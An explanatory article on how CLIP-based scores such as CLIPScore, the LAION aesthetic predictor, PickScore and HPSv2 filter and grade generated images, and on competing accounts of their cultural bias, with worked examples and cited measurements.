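# Cultural Bias in CLIP-Based Scores for Generated Images

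## How pictures are scored with CLIP, and where the scores are used

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Researchers who build image generators (programs such as Stable Diffusion that turn a written prompt into a picture) use scores derived from CLIP to choose the pictures a generator is trained on and to grade the pictures it produces. Both tasks involve far more pictures than people could look at, so researchers use the scores in place of human judgment.

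CLIP scores may be culturally biased, meaning that they work better for some parts of the world than for others. A picture of a kitchen in Ohio might score higher than an equally good picture of a kitchen in Accra. A stereotyped picture of Accra might score higher than one of a street that people in Accra would recognise. A correct picture of a festival might get the same score as one with the wrong clothes. Researchers disagree about which of these happens and how much it matters.

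### CLIP and the cosine

As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe it, CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a text into another vector of the same length (512 numbers in the version named ViT-B/32). The match between picture and text is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

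cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 pictures, each paired with text that appeared with it on a web page. The training program computes the cosine between every picture and every text in the batch, about a billion combinations. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines of the original pairs and lower the others. Nobody labels the pictures for training, so whatever text someone once put next to a picture counts as the correct match.

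CLIP multiplies the cosines by a factor learned during training, capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. At a factor of 100, a caption gets half of the probability if its cosine is just over 0.10 higher than those of 32,767 equally bad rivals. CLIP can therefore do well at its training task while its cosines fall in a narrow band, as they do in practice. Even gaps of one or two hundredths carry information, and they can carry bias too.

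CLIP's training data lean towards the English-speaking web because of how they were collected. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 query terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting collection as 400 million English-text pairs. A garment or dish without a common English name was less likely to be included.

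### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a grade. They wanted to judge captions rather than generated pictures: given a photograph and a caption that a machine wrote, how good is the caption? Older measures compared the caption with several that people had written for the same photograph. CLIPScore needs no such references. With c for the caption's vector and v for the picture's,

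CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A cosine of 0.28 gives 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.70. The factor 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and generally saw values between zero and about 0.4, so the multiplication stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1. The theoretical maximum is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes. Researchers who grade image generators use the same formula but reverse the roles, judging the picture against a fixed prompt.

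Many papers drop the factor of 2.5 and report 100 times the cosine, as *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) does. A cosine of 0.28 can therefore appear as 0.28, 0.70 or 28.

CLIPScore worked well for captions that literally describe everyday photographs. Hessel and colleagues assembled 250 private photographs that had never been online, with two machine-written captions for each, and CLIPScore picked the caption that at least two of three human judges preferred in 86% of cases. Agreement among the judges was 93%. The score worked badly on news photographs from the New York Times, where the right caption depends on facts the picture doesn't show. There it agreed with people 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while METEOR, an older measure that compares words with a reference caption, reached 93%. This result is relevant to culture because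 whether a picture shows the right ceremony often depends on the same kind of background knowledge. Hessel and colleagues also warned that a score of this type reflects the biases of CLIP's training data.

### Aesthetic predictors and preference scorers

CLIPScore measures only how well a picture matches its text, so a dull or ugly picture can score well if it shows what the text describes. Two other families of scorers are meant to measure what people like.

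An aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes a picture's CLIP vector and returns a predicted beauty rating. The best-known one comes from LAION, an organisation that publishes very large open collections of web pictures. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how the LAION team collected pictures that people had rated in answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?", largely from a photo-contest website and a collection of AI-generated pictures. The team then fitted a linear model:

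rating = w · v + b

Here v is again the picture's CLIP vector, and the fitting procedure sets w and b. The model treats beauty as a single direction in CLIP's space and rates a picture by how far it lies in that direction. The team also tried deeper networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept the linear model because its ranking of web pictures looked best to them. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so an aesthetic predictor has no information about which country or custom a user asked for.

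Preference scorers do take the prompt into account. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application where people typed a prompt, received two pictures and clicked on the one they preferred. They then fine-tuned a large CLIP model (that is, continued its training) on 583,747 of these choices, which took under an hour on eight graphics processors. The result is PickScore. For a prompt x and a picture y the score is still CLIP's cosine, multiplied by a learned constant T:

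s(x, y) = T × cos(x, y)

Given two pictures for the same prompt, a formula called the softmax turns their scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers the first:

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

With scores of 22 and 21, p₁ is about 0.73, and with equal scores it is 0.5. Training adjusts CLIP to bring these probabilities close to the recorded choices.

Only the difference s₁ − s₂ affects p₁, so adding five points to the score of every picture for one prompt changes none of the predictions. Training on choices between two pictures for the same prompt therefore does not directly constrain how a good picture of a Norwegian wedding scores relative to a good picture of a Nigerian one. People still routinely compare and average such scores across prompts.

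Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used the same method, with the same softmax and 798,090 choices, to make a scorer called HPSv2. They report its score as 100 times the cosine. On animation prompts, the twenty generators in their benchmark scored from 23.34 to 28.24. A primitive generator and an excellent one therefore differ by only 0.05 in cosine, and a shift of half a point in the score would change the order of several closely ranked generators.

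The scorers' accuracy at predicting human choices varies a good deal between tests. On the clicks that Kirstain and colleagues collected, PickScore was right 70.5% of the time, plain CLIP 60.8%, and LAION's aesthetic predictor 56.8%, the same as random guessing (which exceeds 50% because the scoring gives partial credit for ties). On the test set of Wu and colleagues, the aesthetic predictor reached 76.8% and plain CLIP 65.1%. The aesthetic predictor probably did better there because Wu and colleagues mixed outputs from nine generators of very uneven quality, so polish alone was often enough to predict the choice. Kirstain and colleagues also observed that PickScore often chose prettier pictures than plain CLIP did, and that these sometimes followed the prompt less faithfully.

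Some popular scorers do not use CLIP. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists nine public scorers and the models they are built on. One of them, *ImageReward* (2023), was trained on 136,892 compared pairs and uses BLIP, a different image-and-text network. VQAScore gives the question "Does this figure show {text}?" to a model that answers questions about pictures, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HPSv2, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that can also take pictures as input. But to choose real photographs as examples of high quality, Ma, Shui and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor over their collection and kept the top 10% in each category. If that was the usual LAION model, which seems likely, CLIP-based aesthetic scores still shaped the data behind HPSv3.

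| Scorer | Underlying network | Takes the prompt into account | What it learned from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | yes | web picture-text pairs only |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP (image side) | no | ratings from 1 to 10 |
| PickScore | CLIP, fine-tuned | yes | users' choices between two pictures |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned | yes | hired raters' rankings |
| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | hired raters' rankings |
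| VQAScore | question-answering model | yes | no preference data |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | yes | hired raters' and users' choices |

### Filtering and grading

The biggest use of CLIP scores is to filter training data. Many pictures on web pages come with text that is only a file name or an advertisement, and a generator learns little from such pairs. CLIP filtering computes the cosine for each picture-text pair and keeps the pair only if the cosine exceeds a threshold. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, set the threshold at 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for texts in other languages, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs. The pair with a CLIPScore of 0.70 in the example above would fall exactly on the English threshold.

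A score threshold applies to only one version of CLIP, because different versions need different cut-offs to keep the same share of image-text pairs. *DataComp* (2023), a test bed for dataset filters with a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, includes a filter that keeps the best-matching 30%. According to Hong and colleagues, the cut-off for this filter is 0.281 with the ViT-B/32 version and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

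Thresholds also magnify small differences in scores. In an invented example, cosines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cut-off keeps 10% of the pairs from one country. If the cosines for another country run just 0.01 lower, the same cut-off keeps 6.9% of its pairs, a share almost a third smaller. A gap that is easy to miss in a table of average scores can therefore change the make-up of a training set. Hong and colleagues, among others, have measured what real filters remove.

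Aesthetic filtering works the same way but uses a predicted aesthetic rating. Of roughly 2.4 billion LAION pairs with English captions, 600 million have a predicted rating of 5 or more, and 12 million reach 6. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the pictures rated 5 or more, so a cutoff on the output of one linear formula excluded about three quarters of the English pairs.

After this basic training, many developers tune a generator further on pairs of its own pictures, one marked as better and one as worse. A scorer can do the marking. Shen and colleagues used this method to train a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. The model produced 16 candidates per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a training pair. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling pairs at scale with PickScore and HPSv2 as a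 common approach. This training shifts the generator towards whatever the scorer rates highly. Shen and colleagues found, for example, that HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to pictures with bright light, vivid colours and rich detail, while PickScore shows the opposite tendency.

To grade a generator, a researcher runs it on a fixed list of prompts, averages the scores and reports the average next to those of other generators. *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) is typical in reporting CLIPScore, an aesthetic score and ImageReward side by side.

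### What is still in use in 2026

Specialists have known for some time that CLIPScore is no longer the best metric. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared a range of metrics with human ratings on prompts that combine several objects, attributes and relations. No metric was best in every category, and CLIPScore never ranked among the top ones, although the paper cites eleven works that use it. Aesthetic scores did poorly throughout, as expected, because they don't measure how well an image matches its prompt.

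The recipes that developers published in 2026 show a partial changeover:

- *BlendFusion* (2026) offers the old pair as an optional last filter: it discards pictures whose CLIPScore or LAION aesthetic score is too low.
- *Fine-T2I* (2026) keeps a picture only if a newer aesthetic predictor gives it more than 5.5. For the match with the prompt it rejects HPSv2 and HPSv3 as too lenient and turns to a vision-language judge, that is, a language model that can take pictures as input and that answers questions about them.
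- *JoyAI-Image* (2026) requires an aesthetic score of at least 3.0 early in training and 4.6 later, then adds a vision-language judge of beauty for the final stages.
- *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) has no trained aesthetic predictor. It uses recent relatives of CLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph".
- *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) leaves both jobs to a vision-language judge, which scores beauty and prompt match from 0 to 100.
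- *WeLM-Image* (2026) relies on an in-house aesthetic model inspired by pairwise preferences.

Six recipes are a small sample, and developers do not always name their models. *HiDream-I1* (2025) used LAION's aesthetic model, while its successor *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) mentions only "an aesthetic scoring model". Still, it seems fairly clear that developers are moving the check on prompt match from CLIPScore to vision-language judges. CLIPScore now appears mainly as one column among several in tables of results. Almost all developers still use an aesthetic threshold, though the network that computes the score is changing. Older choices also still affect every generator and dataset that descends from a CLIP-filtered collection.

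### Three faults that go by the name of bias

In a paper, calling one of these scores culturally biased can mean at least three things. Here, q is the quality that people who know the culture would assign to a picture, and s is the score.

- A cultural penalty: two pictures have the same q, but s is lower for the one that shows another culture, or whose prompt names one.
- Misordering: of two pictures for the same prompt, the one with the lower q gets the higher s.
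- Blindness to cultural errors: q drops because something in the picture is wrong for the culture, and s hardly moves.

The harm from a biased score depends on how the score is used. A cultural penalty does harm when one threshold is used to filter all pictures, or when someone compares average scores across countries. It does no harm when scores are used only to choose between two pictures for the same prompt, as long as the penalty depends on the prompt and not on how local a picture looks, because both pictures then carry the same penalty. Misordering matters most in tuning, which trains the generator to produce the kinds of pictures that score highest, and it can occur even if every country has the same average score.

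A low average score does not prove a penalty. Berry and colleagues translated English prompts into Finnish, generated pictures from the translations and scored them against the English originals. The average CLIP score (100 times the cosine) was 16.41 for the Finnish prompts and 31.39 for the English ones. The generator evidently could not follow much Finnish, so the low scores were probably fair. Prompts with the word "pizza", which both languages share, often produced better pictures. To show a penalty, people who know what the pictures should look like must first establish that they are equally good.

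CLIPScore can stay nearly the same while pictures get much worse. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of how generators depict different countries, had models edit pictures over five steps. Human quality ratings fell by 44.2% on average, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale. Average scores for different countries stayed between 3.0 and 3.3, but this is weak evidence of fairness because the score also missed the drop in quality. CLIP's training may partly explain this. The model learns to match captions to pictures within random batches from the web, which mostly requires telling apart very different subjects, such as weddings and lorries, and seldom requires telling one region's wedding dress from a neighbouring region's.

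### Rank correlation and the word "Western"

Most tests of a scorer against people report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho. Both the scorer and the human judges put the same n items in order, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if people rank five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the scorer ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then four pictures are off by one place, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

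Rho depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting the same amount from all of them doesn't change it. If a scorer takes three points off every picture of Ethiopia, a rho computed on Ethiopian pictures alone stays the same, and the penalty shows up only when the sample mixes countries. Within a single country, rho falls if the scorer puts pictures in the wrong order or can't tell them apart. The meaning of rho also depends on what is being ranked. Hessel and colleagues reported rho of 0.59 and 0.63 between CLIPScore and two human measures, but they were ranking 12 captioning systems by average score, and they had concerns about the small number of systems. A scorer can rank whole systems well and still be a poor guide to which of two pictures is better.

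"Western" is a looser term. Authors usually mean North America and Western Europe, often with Australia and New Zealand, but they apply the word to different things: the country a picture shows, the country or language of the website it came from, or a general look. For instance, Hong and colleagues use it when they compare countries, and also examine how often pictures from U.S. and British news sites pass the filter. A photograph of a wedding in Lagos, with an English caption on a British news site, is Western by its source and language but not by what it shows.

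## Four views of what the scores get wrong

Researchers disagree about why a score can show a cultural penalty, misordering or blindness to cultural errors. Some hold that the scores apply a Western standard, and others that they reward stereotypes. A more forgiving view is that they are crude tools that work well except when used to judge culture. The most radical view is that no single number could be right for everybody.

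### A Western standard

On this view, the bias comes from the people who supplied the training data. Pictures score high when they resemble what the scorer was trained to treat as correct or good. For CLIP, that means the pairings of pictures and text on the English-speaking web, and for LAION's aesthetic predictor, it means pictures that people rated highly. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced those ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. LAION's founder then chose between versions of the predictor by his own taste. If this is right, a picture loses points for being unlike what these people photographed, captioned and liked, even when people who know the subject find nothing wrong with it. Taylor and colleagues call this judging of art by white Western taste an "imperial gaze", a term from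 E. Ann Kaplan's work on film.

The view also holds that the standard spreads through data filtering. Hong and colleagues consider it plausible that a CLIP filter tends to select a mixture like CLIP's own training data, though nobody can check this because OpenAI never released that data. They use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter removes a larger share of image-text pairs from groups that were already rare. For example, if 10% of a pool comes from West Africa, and 20% of those pairs pass the filter compared with 30% of the rest, West Africa's share falls to about 7%. Image generators and new versions of CLIP are then trained on the filtered data, and those new versions can be used to filter more data and score more images.

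Hong and colleagues also object to the word "quality". Filter designers pick a filter because models trained on its output do well on certain tests, which mostly measure object recognition, so the choice of tests determines what counts as good data. Yet designers often treat quality as a property of the data that a good filter uncovers.

The weak point in the case for cultural bias is the inference that non-Western images score lower because they are non-Western. Hong and colleagues concede that websites differ in how carefully they caption their pictures, which would change how many image-caption pairs pass even with an unbiased scorer. They reply that the loss matters whatever its cause, which is true but doesn't establish the cause. Taylor and colleagues offer a similar rival explanation for the aesthetic predictor's scores when they say it could be described more accurately as a measure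 of photorealism. A  predictor that favors realistic pictures would give low scores to a great deal of non-Western art, and to Western work such as Picasso's, regardless of where the art came from.

This view predicts that, of two equally good pictures, the more Western-looking one will score higher, whether or not the prompt names a place. It also predicts that their ranking will change if people from outside the West supply the captions and ratings.

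### A reward for the stereotype

To check whether a picture looks as if it comes from Africa, a researcher can compute its CLIPScore against a text that names the region. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, call this Region-CLIPScore. They recommend avoiding it or using it with caution, because it may favour stereotypes over realistic pictures.

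One reason could be what people choose to mention in captions. Someone who photographs her own kitchen in Accra has little reason to add "in Africa", while a travel agent or a charity does. Taylor and colleagues similarly point out that captions may not mention that someone is European, because writers treat whiteness as the default. If so, English captions containing "Africa" would mostly accompany images of what outsiders find remarkable about it.

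Perfectly representative captions would not remove the problem, because CLIP learns by matching pictures with texts within a batch. For a kind of picture y and a text x, a model with unlimited data and capacity would do this best with the score

log( P(y | x) / P(y) ) + constant

Here P(y | x) is how often that kind of picture appears with the text, and P(y) is how often it appears at all. Their ratio measures how distinctive a picture is for the text, which can be very different from how typical it is. In an invented example, paved city streets make up 40% of the pictures captioned "Africa" and 50% of all pictures, while thatched huts make up 10% and 0.1%. The ratio is 0.8 for the streets and 100 for the huts, so the huts score far higher even though streets are four times as common in the pictures captioned "Africa". Real versions of CLIP only approximate this formula, but it shows why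 a better-trained CLIP isn't necessarily less stereotyped.

*CuRe* (2025), a study of how generators handle rarely pictured cultural artefacts, explains that similarity scores depend on the training data containing enough pairings of an artefact with its region. Such pairings are plentiful for clichés but almost absent for a garment that few English captions mention, so the score may give no credit to an image that depicts the garment correctly.

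The same tendency seems to extend to gender. In the image-text pairs that Hong and colleagues examined, texts with the word "technology" passed the CLIP filter more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women. They concluded that the filter ranks pairs by a stereotyped notion of how well image and text match. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that CLIPScore may also reward gendered wording where it is inappropriate.

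A defender of Region-CLIPScore could answer that any test of whether a picture looks African has to use features that set Africa apart, and a plain bag on a tiled floor has none. This seems right, and it suggests the mistake is that researchers read "recognisably from a place" as "representative of a place". Hall and colleagues found that in-region judges, meaning people who live in the region shown, often accept plain pictures as representative when out-of-region judges don't.

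This view predicts that the scores will rank images in the wrong order. When the text names a country, the more exaggerated of two pictures should score higher, and much of its lead should disappear when the country's name is removed from the text. The score should also agree better with judges from outside the region who share the cliché.

### A sound tool with a narrow purpose

On the third view, CLIPScore's cultural failures are further examples of a limitation that Hessel and colleagues reported from the start with news photographs. The score measures literal match and does not account for background knowledge, so using it to judge whether a bride's cloth is right for the region is a misuse.

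The best evidence for this view comes from Object-CLIPScore, CLIPScore computed against the name of an object. Hall and colleagues found that when the score is above a certain threshold, the object is consistently in the picture, and that the score is about equally informative wherever the human judges live. The flat scores in *Exposing Blindspots* also fit this view. If repeated editing ruins a picture of a house but the house is still recognizable, a score based only on the subject should change little.

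Holders of this view can also point to what CLIP filtering has achieved. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that it makes large collections practical to build where human checking would be intractable. One person judging a pair every two seconds, day and night, would need about 3,200 years to check the 50 billion candidates in their collection. The filtered data also worked for training models. A small CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION pairs came within 0.4 percentage points of OpenAI's equivalent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into object categories, while a larger one fell 2.8 points short.

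*DataComp* provides a more controlled comparison. Its designers fixed the training program and the amount of computation, so that only the choice of training pairs varied. They trained a new CLIP model on each filtered set and ran it on 38 tests of classifying pictures and matching them with texts. These are the results for a pool of 1.28 billion pairs:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
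| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 0.437 |
| English text, caption length, picture size | 298 million | 51.6% | 0.458 |
| Caption names an ImageNet category | 317 million | 56.1% | 0.466 |
| Picture resembles ImageNet pictures | 293 million | 57.2% | 0.476 |
| LAION's rule (English, cosine above 0.28) | 130 million | 55.3% | 0.501 |
| Top 30% by CLIP cosine | 384 million | 57.8% | 0.529 |
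| Top 30% and resembles ImageNet pictures | 140 million | 63.1% | 0.537 |

All three filters that use a CLIP threshold have a higher average than the filters that don't. The gain does not come from having less data, since random subsets of the pool never beat larger ones. With the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, the average rose from 0.621 without a filter to 0.650 with the CLIP threshold and 0.663 with the combined filter. The model trained on the combined filter's data reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's original model with the same computation. With the smallest pool, however, the CLIP threshold alone beat the combined filter, and with the largest, LAION's rule did best at matching pictures with texts.

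This is a strong case for CLIP filtering as a way to train models that recognise objects, but a weaker one for its cultural neutrality. The winning filter selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and earlier research cited by Hall and colleagues found ImageNet overwhelmingly skewed towards North America and Western Europe. *DataComp* tested CLIP models, so its results apply only indirectly to image generators. On geographically diverse pictures, its models did better than models trained on ImageNet but worse than models fine-tuned on diverse, curated collections. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that filtering with CLIP introduces CLIP's flaws and biases.

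People also disagree about where proper use ends. OpenAI declared every deployed use of CLIP out of scope in the model's documentation. Hong and colleagues cite this as an argument against CLIP filtering, which a defender of the third view would like to keep.

On this view, the score should miss cultural detail about equally for every culture. Object checks should work as well for Ghana as for Germany, and the score should be about as bad at telling a Bavarian costume from a Tyrolean one as at telling apart two West African cloths. If it does much better on the Alpine pair, it is less sensitive to detail from some cultures than from others, which would support the first view.

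### No single right answer

The fourth view rejects the first three views' assumption that a picture has a single true quality q that the score should track.

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. For a wink, a thin description would be that an eye closed, and a thick one would be that someone signaled to a friend. Similarly, a thin evaluation of a picture covers visible facts, while a thick evaluation covers what the picture means to the people it shows, who help decide what to measure.

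In workshops in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, participants judged pictures of their own cultures along five dimensions. Incorrectness requires the least interpretation. For example, Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has one shape, which a picture either matches or doesn't. Missingness is the absence of things people expect, such as beaches in pictures of an island. Specificity is about whether a sari, for instance, is Marathi or just generically Indian. A picture of the Sinhalese new year lacks coherence if it combines Tamil clothes with Chinese-looking lanterns. Connotation is the impression a picture leaves. Beards are accurate for many Pakistani men, but participants saw a Western stereotype when every man had one.

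Participants also disagreed with each other, and more information would not always have resolved their disagreements. Some participants in Pakistan felt that showing women only in traditional clothes made the country look backward. One replied that pictures should represent the culture rather than a small minority of women. Another answered that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society.

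No score that rates pictures one at a time can implement that last suggestion. If traditional dress scores 0.8 and modern dress 0.7, four traditional pictures average 0.8, while three traditional pictures and one modern one average 0.775. Whatever the two scores are, no mixture averages higher than four pictures of the higher-scoring kind. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes an evaluation in which members of each culture compare ranges of pictures rather than single ones.

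Disagreement also limits how accurate a single score can be. If 60% of people prefer picture A and 40% prefer B, a scorer that must pick one will be wrong for at least 40% of them. A preference scorer can represent the split through its softmax, with a score difference of about 0.41, but a developer who keeps the top-scoring picture will keep A every time. Averaging hides the split altogether, because a picture that everyone rates 5 has the same mean as one that half the raters give 9 and the other half give 1. Taylor and colleagues therefore want measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, rather than a better universal beauty score. These measures would leave open whether the quality they describe is desirable.

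The obvious objection is that thick evaluation is hard to scale, as Qadri and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can hold a workshop about 50 billion pairs. The argument can also be taken too far, because people who disagree about dress may still agree that the lanterns are wrong, and a score that caught such errors would be worth having.

If this view is right, judges from the same region will disagree with one another, and agreement between scores and people will level off no matter how much the underlying model improves.

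### Which views fit together

Several of the views are compatible, and some researchers hold more than one. Taylor and colleagues combine the first and fourth, arguing that the aesthetic predictor reflects Western taste and that replacing it with another universal taste would not solve the problem. Hall and colleagues report support for three of the views, finding that Region-CLIPScore may favour stereotypes, that Object-CLIPScore is reliable with a threshold, and that people in different regions disagree enough for majority votes to hide their differences. Qadri and colleagues also allow for the third view, since they think thin measures may suit landmarks.

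One of the first two views is that the scores favor images that look Western, and the other is that they favor images that look exotic. These views conflict only if they concern the same scorer and the same text. An aesthetic predictor takes only the image as input, so it can't favor a Ghanaian cliché for matching a prompt that mentions Ghana. CLIPScore can, because it compares the image with the prompt. A developer who applies both could end up with glossy, well-lit stereotypes, which would support both views. In a broad sense the stereotype is also a Western standard, since it reflects how outsiders see a place. But the two biases call for different repairs. Training on more African photographs with English captions might reduce a penalty for unfamiliarity and still leave the most distinctive pictures with the highest scores.

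The sharper disagreement is between the third view and the first two, over whether the errors consistently lean in one direction. Errors with no consistent direction tend to cancel out over millions of pictures, but a small consistent bias remains, and thresholds and tuning magnify it.

### A wedding in Ghana

An invented case shows where the predictions part. A generator receives the prompt "a wedding in Ghana" and produces three equally sharp pictures, each with a bride and groom:

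- Westernised: a white gown and a dark suit on a lawn, as in an American bridal magazine.
- Stereotyped: bright prints, beads and drummers in front of thatched huts.
- Authentic: a couple in kente, a woven Ghanaian cloth, under a hired canopy in a family courtyard, with relatives on plastic chairs and cars parked behind.

The labels are open to question. Many Ghanaian couples also marry in church in a white gown, so the dress in the first picture may be realistic and only the setting wrong. Someone who holds the fourth view would object to labeling only one of the three pictures authentic.

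| View | Predicted scores | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western standard | Westernised first, most clearly with an aesthetic predictor; no firm order for the other two | The authentic picture regularly matches or beats the Westernised one |
| Reward for the stereotype | With CLIPScore, stereotyped first and Westernised last; the lead shrinks if the text is only "a wedding" | The authentic picture regularly beats the stereotyped one when the text names Ghana |
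| Sound tool, narrow purpose | All three pass a check for "wedding"; their order on the full prompt is unreliable | The same order recurs across many such sets, or the check for "wedding" fails more often for Ghana than for Germany |
| No single right answer | Any order is wrong for a sizeable share of Ghanaian judges; the best set of pictures is mixed | Ghanaian judges of different ages, regions and religions nearly all give the same order |

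## Whether CLIP similarity favours the West or the stereotype

CLIPScore compares a picture with a text, so researchers can test it for cultural bias by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The results of the two kinds of test look contradictory. Adding the word "African" to a photograph's caption lowers the score, but when researchers keep a text about Africa fixed and change the picture, the pictures with the most clichés seem to get the highest scores.

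### One photograph, several captions

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues at Oracle ran the cleanest test of wording, in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*. They captioned photographs with a single prominent object from a template, for instance "There is a bed." Then they put an adjective before the noun and measured how far the score for the same photograph moved from its score with a neutral caption. Some neutral captions contained a word of similar length, such as "typical" or "plain", to rule out an effect of longer sentences.

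These are the median changes on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, for CLIPScore and for a vision-language judge based on GPT-5:

| Adjective | CLIPScore | GPT-5 judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| European | +0.8% | +0.6% |
| Oceanian | −0.8% | −0.5% |
| Russian | −3.5% | −2.7% |
| Arab | −3.8% | −2.8% |
| Asian | −4.0% | −3.0% |
| African | −7.0% | −5.4% |

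A 7% loss lowers a cosine of 0.28 to 0.26. That drop is twice the gap in the first section's invented filtering example, where the gap reduced the share of one country's pairs that survived filtering by almost a third. The conversion is rough because the paper's tables are inconsistent about the scale of its scores. The median CLIPScore is between 0.83 and 0.92 for every category of object, but between 0.45 and 0.62 for every size of object.

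The ranking of the adjectives only roughly separates the West from everyone else. "Russian" lowered the score about as much as "Arab" or "Asian", and "Oceanian" barely changed it. Other irrelevant changes affected the score just as much. "Expensive" lowered it by 6.2%, nearly as much as "African", while "cheap" raised it by 2.0%. Turning the photograph upside down raised CLIPScore by 6.9% and the GPT-5 judge's score by almost the same amount, which is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment.

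Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether people thought the changes mattered. Three English speakers compared the two versions in each of 480 pairs. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of the pairs, where "acceptable" included captions that a judge found only partially correct. A majority called the versions equally good in 96.6%. But only 40 of the 480 pairs tested a cultural adjective, and the others tested flipped, moved or blurred pictures and other kinds of adjective. The paper gives no separate result for those 40, which could in principle include all 16 pairs without a majority for "equally good".

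In a stronger check, Agarwal and colleagues took 732 human-written captions that already contained one of their adjectives, a cultural one in 412 cases, and replaced the adjective with a neutral or contrasting word. Captions with "African" scored about 5% lower than their neutral versions, while captions with "American" or "European" scored 0.5% to 1% higher. When the template test was repeated on three other collections of captioned pictures, the average CLIPScore change for "American", "European", "Asian" and "African" was about −2%, close to the −2.25% average for the same adjectives on COCO. The GPT-5 judge's scores on these collections changed by less than 1% on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

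Part of the explanation may be where CLIP's text encoder places the words. Agarwal and colleagues constructed a direction in CLIP's text space that runs from unpleasant words to pleasant ones:

v = average(good, nice, …, beautiful) − average(bad, ugly, …, terrible)

The dot product of an adjective's CLIP vector with v, the direction from unpleasant to pleasant, measures how far the adjective lies towards the pleasant end. Across the seven cultural adjectives, the rank correlation between this dot product and the change in CLIPScore was about 0.70. For phrases such as "African bed", it was about 0.78. Adjectives nearer the unpleasant end tended to lower the score more.

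Seven adjectives are too few to establish much. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would give a rho this far from zero almost one time in ten, although the paper reports a probability below 1 in 100. The paper is also inconsistent about "cheap". It lists the word among the adjectives that are towards the unpleasant end and lower scores, then describes it as slightly positive in both respects. An unpleasant association is a plausible cause of the "African" penalty, but the correlation is weak evidence for it.

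The practical worry is that such shifts could decide which of two similar systems comes out ahead. To estimate this risk, Agarwal and colleagues drew pairs of shifts, δ and δ′, at random from those they had measured and computed how often

δ′ − δ > 0.007

The number 0.007 is the first system's lead, or 0.7% of a scale from 0 to 1. The order flips if the second system gains more than this relative to the first. For cultural adjectives and CLIPScore, this happened 16% of the time, compared with 36% for moving the object to another corner of the picture. The calculation treats the two shifts as independent, which overstates the risk if both systems write captions with the same adjective. At least some of the paper's other risk figures must be wrong, because it reports risks above 70% for a smaller lead, and the probability can't exceed 50% when δ and δ′ are interchangeable.

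One correction, which needs no retraining, subtracts from each score a multiple of its measured sensitivity to irrelevant changes. It lowered the flip risk for cultural adjectives from 16% to 9% and the typical cultural shift from 3.4% to 2.2%. It changed CLIPScore's accuracy at predicting which caption people choose by less than one percentage point.

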